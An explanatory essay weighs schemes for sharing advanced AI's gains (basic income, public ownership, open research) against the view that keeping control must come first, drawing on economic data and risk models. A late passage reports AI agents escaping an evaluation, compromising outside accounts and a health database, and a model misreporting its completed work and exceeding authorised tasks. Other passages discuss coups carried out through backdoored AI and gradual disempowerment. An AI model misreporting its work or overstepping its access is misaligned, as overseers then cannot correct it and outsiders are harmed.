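# Sharing the gains from advanced AI, and whether alignment must come first: public ownership, universal basic income and radical transparency compared

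## Who gains when machines do the work

Most adults today live on wages, their own or a relative's. If machines come to do most valuable work, the income from that work will go to whoever owns the machines, and far fewer people own productive assets than have jobs. Economists, politicians and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed remedies, including regular cash payments to everyone and public stakes in AI companies. Some researchers would also open AI research to the public. Others think that keeping control of AI systems must come first, because no scheme for sharing the gains will hold if people lose that control.

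The most extreme case in these debates is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better and more cheaply than people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use nearly this definition in their survey of policy proposals, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, and add that the transition has not happened yet. "Advanced AI" is a looser, everyday term that also covers much less capable systems.

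### Why wages spread income and assets do not

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which people receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as companies, equipment and buildings. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in developed countries has mostly moved between 20 and 40 per cent. Most income has therefore reached people through work.

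Pay is unequal, but there is a limit to how unequal it can get, because workers have to do the thinking in person and, as Growiec and colleagues put it, "everyone has exactly one brain". A surgeon may earn many times what a cleaner earns, but she cannot buy other surgeons' brains and hire them out. By contrast, people can accumulate shares and buildings without limit and leave them to their children.

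The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first printed 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that has since gone offline, and then corrected it. The second decimal is therefore not very reliable, but wealth is clearly more unequal than income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

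Publicly traded shares are even more concentrated. Nobody seems to have measured their Gini coefficient directly, so Trammell and Patel estimate it from the holdings of four groups. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of public stock, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the bottom half owns 1 per cent. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.9. Holdings within the top 1 per cent are surely very unequal too, so they put the true figure "well over 0.9". In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no stock of any kind.

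If nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would depend almost entirely on who owns capital. Trammell and Patel calculate that the US Gini coefficient for income would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 if automation benefited every kind of asset equally. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the US figure to exceed 0.75 because assets will not gain equally. Roughly half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The gains would go to shares, especially those in young companies that only founders, early employees and large private investors can buy.

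The usual explanation for why this has not happened already, after two centuries of machinery, is that machines have needed people. A barber's chair and scissors earn nothing without a barber, and the more equipment there is for each worker, the more an hour of that worker's time is worth. More capital has therefore tended to raise wages and lower the return on capital. This effect ends only when machines can work without people. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could even raise labour's share of income as long as human labour remains a bottleneck for some important goods. Their conclusion about extreme inequality depends on full automation, and they make no claim about when that will come.

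### Income, ownership and access

The main proposals for spreading the gains fall into three groups: sharing the money that the machines earn, sharing ownership of the machines, and sharing knowledge of the technology and the means to use it.

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which a government would normally finance from taxes. It gives recipients purchasing power but no say over the companies that pay the tax. A windfall clause also shares money. Under such a clause, a company promises in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

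Ownership can be collective or individual. Under public ownership, the state or a public fund owns all or part of AI companies or their equipment. The fund might be a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or payments to citizens. The usual example is Norway, which taxes oil at 78 per cent and puts the money into such a fund. Universal basic capital (UBC) instead gives each person an asset that earns income, such as company shares. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* describes a plan to spread ownership of the AI economy more widely by requiring listed companies above a certain market value to contribute 2 per cent of that value.

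Sharing access is less familiar as economic policy. It could mean a basic allowance of compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI) for every citizen, or lower prices for AI services in poor countries. It could also mean radical transparency, which would open nearly all frontier AI research to outsiders. People would gain the ability to build something, or to check what a company is building, rather than income or shares.

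The families overlap in practice. A sovereign wealth fund that pays citizens a yearly dividend, for example, combines common ownership of assets with income payments. Proposals within each family can also differ in timing. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, argues for predistribution, which means spreading ownership of assets beforehand instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards. (Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies whose wealth is at issue, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI.) They count skills and access to AI tools as assets. Their American precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning soldiers education, housing loans and business loans, and so left them with assets that kept producing income.

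Huang and Manning argue against waiting because they fear that by the time a country needs redistribution on a huge scale, the owners of AI may have enough bargaining power to avoid the tax, and citizens too little to insist on it. They concede that an early UBI could count as predistribution if people used it to acquire skills and tools before the disruption arrived. Part of their objection to UBI is therefore about when governments would introduce it. The rest is a claim that assets do something for people that cash does not, which needs a separate argument.

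### Where matters stand in late 2026

AI companies' revenue is large and has grown very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over nine months, roughly thirteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

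The growth is not uniform. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. Together the two companies' quarterly revenue is still well under 1 per cent of US output, so direct payments to them are too small to have changed the national split between wages and capital much so far.

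Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, over the nine months, which implies a total of about $19 billion, more than half of its revenue. It had only about 5,300 employees. Much of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to the suppliers of chips and data centres, while shareholders have gained from the company's rising value.

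Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November gives an unusually clear view of who owns an AI company. The seven co-founders together hold about 10 per cent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their personal equity to charity. Google and Amazon are among the largest shareholders. Retail investors received 15 per cent of the shares on offer, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That works out at about 1 per cent of the company.

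Trammell and Patel had complained that ordinary savers could not buy into the leading AI start-ups. Anthropic's listing lets them do so, but only after a large rise in its value. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. The gains from that nearly fiftyfold rise went to people and firms who held shares before the public could buy them. Savers with pension or index funds may have gained a little indirectly, through the funds' holdings in Google and Amazon.

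The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most careful American series, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread displacement across the economy. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This figure measures a gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap has widened steadily since the three economists first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

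Economists at Google blamed interest rates rather than AI, Fortune (2026) reports. The contrast between ages is some evidence against this, since higher rates should also hurt older workers in the same occupation. But firms short of money often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. France shows a similar pattern. Antoine Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026) describes a study by HEC Paris and the Banque de France in which permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations after late 2022, against 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Firms hired fewer young people, but there was no wave of dismissals. Interest rates also rose in Europe over the same period, so the French results do not fully rule out interest rates as the cause.

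The wider US labour market has not collapsed. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The result is weaker than it looks, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the labour force. Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration as likely reasons. Discouraged jobseekers were probably not giving up in large numbers, since the number of people outside the labour force who wanted work fell by 547,000, according to official figures in IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

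AI is currently creating jobs for some workers. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because companies were building data centres at a record pace, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Growiec and colleagues think machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work, which would favour manual workers for a time.

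Wages have not collapsed either. Average hourly pay in the private sector was $38.10 in November, up 3 per cent on the year, the smallest rise in almost six years. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October (Deseret News, cited in Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls*, 2026), so pay has probably fallen a little in real terms. This is partly because the war in Iran has pushed up petrol prices, and the fall is hard to attribute to AI.

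### Does control come first?

This section has so far assumed that people will keep directing the machines. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Growiec and colleagues limit their conclusions to a world in which transformative AI is aligned with humans. In their model, a country's residents do not receive income that goes to an autonomous AI, just as they do not receive income that goes to foreign owners. Nor could a government tax or distribute the AI's income if it did not control it.

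One school concludes that distribution matters only once control is secure. The opposing school answers, much as Huang and Manning do, that by then a few owners may have the power to refuse to share. How the gains are shared may itself affect control, though both schools treat the two as separate problems and argue about which comes first. Anthropic's listing let ordinary investors buy shares and, together with a private share sale, left the company with about $230 billion in cash, much of it for the compute that trains stronger models. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. A public fund with votes in an AI company might press for caution, or it might come to depend on the dividends. Open research would let outsiders check a developer's safety work, but it would also let rivals copy its methods. Each proposal therefore has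 to be judged on whether it is worth anything before control is secure and whether adopting it makes control easier or harder to keep.

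## The argument that sharing the gains matters only if control is kept

People who would put control first often make three claims together. The first is that if humans lose control of AI, no scheme for sharing the gains will have any effect. The second is that effort should therefore go to control before distribution. The third is that arguing about distribution now does harm, because it makes superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) look like a prize worth racing for. A person can hold one of these claims without the others, and each needs a different kind of support. The first is close to true by definition, at least if losing control means extinction. The second depends on probabilities and on what effort can achieve. The third depends on how governments and companies react to the debate.

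### Superintelligence as a prize

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument most starkly in *Aligned to whom?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics often ask alignment researchers which humans' values an AI should have. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the question is moot at present because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. They call a superintelligence built under these conditions "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp" because they expect it to kill everyone, including its builders.

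Their advice to world leaders is to treat whether to rush ahead and what to do with a safe superintelligence as separate questions, and to settle the question of rushing first. A government that wrongly believes the first builder will decide how to use the machine has a reason to race, which gives every rival the same reason. If leaders must discuss the eventual use of superintelligence, they should avoid any proposal that encourages others to race or to break a future treaty. The advice also holds that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". An international ban needs no agreement on values, since people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they do not want to die.

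Yudkowsky and Soares call the topic mostly a distraction today, but their answer to their own question is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish to be. If people would still disagree about fundamentals, the AI would look for shared principles for settling those disagreements. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, because that is the obvious point on which many parties could agree.

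That choice weakens the claim that talk of distribution does harm. Yudkowsky and Soares object to schemes in which the winner takes all. They say a scheme that treats everyone alike does not encourage racing, and a credible promise to share widely might even make winning less attractive. They are also writing about what goals to give a superintelligence. A dispute over how to tax profits from office software need not make superintelligence look like a prize. Their claim rests on a plausible account of incentives, and they offer no evidence that debates about distribution have made any government or company race harder.

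### Fighting over a poisoned banana

A harsher version of the same complaint compares people who ask whose values an AI will serve to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana that will kill the winner too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this image in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* and accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that asking "aligned with whom?" can divide people and encourage a race, and that the answer will not matter if everyone ends up dead. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, where a queen schemes to keep her throne while an army of the dead marches on the realm. If the danger from AI is like that, people should put their quarrels aside.

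Carlsmith still thinks the question needs asking, because the standard argument for fearing AI also seems to apply to people. In that argument, two sets of values can agree in everyday cases but lead to very different outcomes when somebody very powerful pursues them to the limit, so an AI whose goals differ slightly from ours might turn the universe into something worthless. But humans' values differ too. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would mostly agree about charity and torture with a negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

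Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on something like this hypothesis, although its fallback principles allow for some lasting disagreement. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than a machine that made only paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal, and he does not conclude that humans are as dangerous as misaligned AI.

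Even if nobody can reliably control advanced AI now, who owns it will matter a great deal if someone solves that problem. Humans could keep control with billions of people sharing power over AI, or with one person commanding all of it, and alignment research does not by itself determine which. Who benefits also has to be worked out separately. An AI system can do exactly what its owner intends and benefit nobody else, while a flawed system of modest ability can benefit millions if people use it within its limits.

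### From "nothing to share" to "control first"

A short formula shows what it takes to get from the claim about having nothing to share to the claim about priority:

expected value = P × V + (1 − P) × L

The claim that no scheme of distribution survives a loss of control means that how wealth is shared can affect the value of the future only if humans keep control. An improvement in distribution still has expected value unless loss of control is certain, and that value is proportional to the probability of keeping control. If that probability is 60 per cent, the improvement has 60 per cent of the value it would have if control were certain.

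Suppose that L is 0, the best possible distribution scores 100, and the distribution we are heading for scores 50. Suppose also that one unit of effort can raise either P by one percentage point or V by two points. These numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Chance of keeping control | Gain from one unit spent on control | Gain from one unit spent on distribution |
|---|---|---|
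| 99% | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, distribution is the better use of effort when P is above 25 per cent, and control is better when P is below it. The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a unit of effort raised V by only half a point, control would be better even at 60 per cent, with an expected gain of 0.5 points against 0.3. In general, the next unit of effort should go to control if the rise in P times (V − L) is larger than P times the rise in V. When L is 0, it should go to whichever of P and V it would raise by the larger percentage. This comparison applies only to the next unit, because once the most promising control projects are funded, the next one may raise P by less, and distribution may become the better use.

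Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that control must come first because they think that P is close to zero if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and that a ban would raise it a great deal. Their conclusion follows if both estimates are right, but the fact that people must be alive to receive a share of the gains is not enough to establish it.

The same conclusion could hold without such a low P if any aligned superintelligence would make everyone so well off that the details of sharing hardly mattered. The worst distribution would then score perhaps 95 and the best 100. With P at 60 per cent, moving from the worst distribution to the best would add 3 points to the expected score, as would raising P to just over 63 per cent. The superintelligence might even work out a fairer distribution than any parliament could. Both ideas assume that the system serves everybody or that its owners are generous.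 If it serves only its owners, and they are not generous, V could be low for most people.

The same formula can be used to assess the claim that campaigning for sharing does harm. With P at 60 per cent and V at 50 again, the expected value is 30. Suppose a campaign raises V to 52 but also encourages racing, which lowers P. If P falls by one point, the expected value rises to 30.68 and the campaign is worthwhile. If P falls by three points, the expected value drops to 29.64. The campaign breaks even at a fall of about 2.3 points, so people who warn against talking about distribution need to show that such talk lowers P by roughly that much.

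The calculation leaves out the time before control is lost. If humans lose control in twenty years, any income shared until then will still have fed and housed people. This matters more to someone who expects a slow transition than to someone who expects superintelligence next year.

### How much to pay for a lower risk

Two economic analyses estimate how much the risk of catastrophe should weigh against the gains from AI. Both treat society as a single consumer, so neither accounts for how the gains are distributed.

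Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth. They divide the road to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability: transformative AI arrives (p1), it takes over the main decisions in society (p2), its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), or they are sound at first but nobody can correct them when they later prove mistaken (p4). The probability of doom, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, is then

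p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

In their model, the economy grows explosively only after AI takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. The best outcome is therefore for people to hand their decisions to an AI that shares their goals and remains open to correction. People would no longer have control in the everyday sense, but the AI would not act against their interests. In their survey with Szkróbka, the two economists conclude that redistribution becomes irrelevant after a takeover.

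The planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year, with no risk from AI, to growth of up to 40 per cent with some chance of immediate extinction. In the central example, growth rises to 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. The highest risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, measured by θ (theta). At θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent. (The paper gives this as 0.0028 per cent in one sentence, but its results table gives a probability of 0.0028.) At θ = 2 the limit is about 1 in 87,000. At θ = 1 it is 45 per cent, and at θ = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

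The jump occurs because wellbeing has a ceiling when θ is above 1, and people well above subsistence are already close to it. A limit of 0.28 per cent means that ordinary growth already provides 99.72 per cent of the welfare that a perfect outcome with AI would provide, so AI could add very little, while extinction would remove everything. Growiec and Prettner urge caution here because the formula assumes that the number describing how people spread their consumption over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should bear, an assumption economists have hardly studied.

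The planner is more tolerant when extinction is certain but comes later. At θ = 1.5, with the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept an AI that was sure to kill everyone if it did so no earlier than about 196 years after the takeover. At θ = 1, the minimum is 42 years. These results depend on discounting, and a planner who gave future people equal weight would never accept certain extinction.

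The ceiling on wellbeing also means that sharing raises average wellbeing less when the poorer person is already far above subsistence. The paper does not pursue this because it sets inequality aside. Applied to individuals, with θ = 1.5, its formula gives a person who consumes four times the subsistence level 50 per cent of the maximum possible wellbeing. At a hundred times subsistence the figure is 90 per cent, and at ten thousand times it is 99 per cent. If one person is at four times subsistence and another at ten thousand, their average is 74.5 per cent, and splitting their consumption equally raises it to 98.6 per cent. If the poorer person starts at a hundred times subsistence instead, an equal split raises the average only from 94.5 to 98.6 per cent.

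So the assumption that makes the planner so afraid of extinction also makes sharing valuable if AI would leave many people poor. If even the losers would be rich by today's standards, sharing adds little and control deserves most of the effort. Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about how poor the losers would be.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. He starts from the value American regulators routinely place on a statistical life, about $10 million. This implies that removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 for each person, which is more than a year's output per person. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit Covid-19,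 which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent.

His baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which would occur after ten years if at all. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The calculation assumes that people give no weight to future generations. If they gave modest weight to a single future generation as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

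Jones has no good data on how well safety spending works, so he ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best safety budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. The best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to escape the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

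In January 2026 Jones put the minimum spending at 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. He said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also argued that action is justified even if the chance of doom is 1 per cent rather than 90 per cent.

This is good support for spending more on control, but it does not show that distribution should wait. Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, and even his baseline leaves 84 per cent of GDP for everything else. At the 1 per cent risk he assumes, distribution keeps 99 per cent of its value. The two causes also don't compete for money in any simple way, because alignment research uses up scientists' time and chips, whereas a cash transfer mostly moves purchasing power from one person to another. Jones suggests taxing the chips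 that AI runs on to pay for safety research, and a government could use the same tax to pay for transfers. The case for putting control first is stronger when it comes to legislators' time and public attention, which are harder to increase. A parliament that spends a year on dividends may not get round to safety law.

### Disagreement about the premise

How much effort people should put into keeping control depends on how likely they are to lose it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and whose mean estimate was above 10 per cent. If the median is the chance of losing control, P is about 90 to 95 per cent, far higher than Yudkowsky and Soares put it. But these are opinions about something that has never happened, so AI experts have no record of forecasting it.

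In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumptions behind such estimates. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because firms and public bodies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important ones, so an AI with strange goals would fail long before it reached that point. They would rather rely on defences around AI systems, such as monitoring and ordinary cybersecurity, than on perfecting the systems' goals. If they are right, P is already high, extra alignment research would add little, and governments have good reason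 to deal with distribution now.

Events in 2026 gave their opponents stronger evidence than they had before. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It was also better at finishing difficult work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to strike a balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.

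Other incidents reached outside OpenAI. Digital Trends reports that the company's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised external accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a separate case, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and suspended similar work with its most capable models while it investigated. Rai reports that an experimental model also accessed an Australian health system's database.

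These cases show that present systems sometimes exceed their authority while pursuing a task, and that the barriers around them have had flaws. They also raise a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who would predict the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had not earned trust. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule that systems must prove themselves before release does not protect outsiders during testing.

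None of this amounts to loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could still stop the training run and withhold the model. The agents that got out were trying to complete an assignment, not defending lasting goals of their own against correction. Whether far more capable systems would have and defend such goals is still disputed. The fact that people stopped these agents is little reassurance, because they could do so only after noticing the problem, and incidents that nobody notices don't appear in any report. This makes the inaccurate accounts of completed work more worrying than the broken barriers. An engineer can close a gap in a network, but an overseer who relies on a system's own account of its actions may not know that anything needs correcting.

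## The argument that sharing cannot wait until alignment is solved

Even if every AI system did what its owner intended and reported truthfully on its work, most people could still end up poor or powerless. People who want to deal with distribution now give four main reasons. An obedient AI serves only its owner. Governments and firms may treat people worse once they no longer need them. Citizens have more bargaining power now than they may have later. Everyone bears the risk of advanced AI, so everyone has a claim on the gains. These reasons don't all support the same policies, because a government can share income without sharing power.

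### What obedient AI does for other people

An obedient AI is most alarming in the hands of someone who wants political power. Seizing a country has always taken many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot, and a dictator still needs them afterwards. In *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask whether a small group could use AI to do without these people.

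Such a coup might begin inside an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how developers use their newest models internally, describes how an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next model could gradually use it to gather power if nobody supervised them. A thief who copied the model could do the same. If AI systems come to run the armed forces, plotters might take them over through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor or instructions that an insider slips in, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In all these cases the AI does what somebody intends.

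A company or country could also gain lasting dominance without a coup. It could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use a temporary lead to shape regulation in its own favour. Faster growth also makes any lead more valuable. If two economies follow the same path and one is a year ahead, the leader is 2 per cent richer when the follower is growing at 2 per cent a year, and 30 per cent richer when the follower is growing at 30 per cent. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening even though the follower stays only a year behind.

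Competition and government regulation limit what the owners of AI companies can do, and a coup of this kind would need far more capable AI than any army relies on today. Sharing money would also do little to prevent a coup, because a monthly payment from the state would not help citizens stop an executive with secret access to a company's most capable models. The obvious remedies are rules about who may use those models, records of what the models do, and outsiders who can inspect those records. People who put control first have their own reasons to want most of this. The danger of coups is therefore a good argument that alignment is not enough, but a weak argument for any particular scheme of payments.

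### Why governments have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which gives them a reason to treat people tolerably well. A state that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant political rights. Even a dictator has to staff the security police with people who might refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than votes.

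AI could end the dependence without anyone planning it. Governments would draw more of their revenue from the profits of AI companies and less from wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for loyal police and troops. Each firm or ministry would have its own reason to replace people, because those that kept them would fall behind.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare dependence on AI revenue to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little by educating its citizens, because it doesn't need to tax what they earn. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI revenue to have even less reason to educate people, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

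Their own evidence shows that the curse is not automatic. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them throughout that period took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's sultan used public services to buy support because he faced the threat of revolt.

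Drago and Laine don't think this would work with advanced AI. A ruler who made concessions could go back to repression later, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt hopeless. They place more hope in Norway's example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

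Rich democracies also support many people who do not work, including pensioners, children and people with severe disabilities. This disproves the claim that states look after only those who are useful to them. It is less reassuring about a future in which hardly anyone works, because pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and almost every worker expects to become a pensioner. The money also comes largely from people whose labour the state still needs. Norway is only a partial test as well, since about 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and no oil state has yet been able to replace its police with machines.

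In an established democracy, ending the need for labour would probably remove one of several reasons governments treat citizens decently. Elections, courts and habit would remain, but nobody knows how long they would last on their own. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. It was 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If the company tax share rises towards the Saudi oil share, governments are coming to depend on a few companies instead of on their citizens.

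### When losing influence means losing control

Kulveit and colleagues count this process as a way of losing control, even though every AI system in it may be aligned with its owner. They apply the word "alignment" to economies and governments as well as machines. A company's AI can maximise profit as instructed, but if AI-run businesses do most of the spending, companies have less reason to make what people want. Elections likewise change less and less of what the government does if ministers cannot follow the reasoning behind their AI's advice, even when that advice is sound.

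In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, perhaps better than today, while machines make a growing share of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

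Whether this is loss of control in the usual sense depends on who is left in charge. If a few owners can still redirect or switch off the machines, humans have kept control, but most people have lost their political power to other humans. Drago and Laine mainly describe this outcome, at least for the early years. Alternatively, even the owners might be unable to change course, because the systems are too complex to understand or because any firm or state that slowed down would lose to its rivals. Humans would then be unable to correct AI that acts against their interests, even without an AI rebellion.

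This possibility makes it less clear that alignment must come first. If poverty and unemployment take away the influence people need to keep AI in check, then distribution affects the chance of keeping control as well as the value of what people share afterwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from the widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people who cannot afford to live, and classifies the whole path under gradual loss of control. Because no single system causes the harm, managing it depends largely on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

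However, the simplest remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, could make the problem worse. People would be less poor but more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments funded by taxing their citizens need those citizens' cooperation. Under this scheme, citizens would need the government's payments, and the government would need little from them. This is one reason some people would rather give citizens capital they control themselves. The argument from dependence is therefore a reason to act early, but it is also a reason to avoid a scheme that lets a government cut off its opponents.

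Accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues among others, points out. But progress might well be interrupted, because companies need customers who can pay, and millions of unemployed voters could elect a government that slows automation long before they lose all influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will use their growing wealth to sway voters and governments. Tobacco companies did this, but they eventually faced heavy regulation.

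### Bargaining while labour still counts

If people's power comes partly from their work, they should use that power while they have it. A strike hurts an employer much less if the employer can replace the strikers. Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley, where companies have offered engineers high salaries, shares and free meals because rivals wanted the same engineers. Huang and Manning similarly argue for spreading assets early.

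The window is still open, since most adults live on wages and governments rely heavily on taxing those wages. It may be starting to close for new workers. In April 2025 Drago and Laine predicted that white-collar firms would first hire fewer junior staff, then dismiss them, and then replace people further up. The later American and French figures for young workers fit the first step, though they don't prove that AI is the cause or that the other steps will follow.

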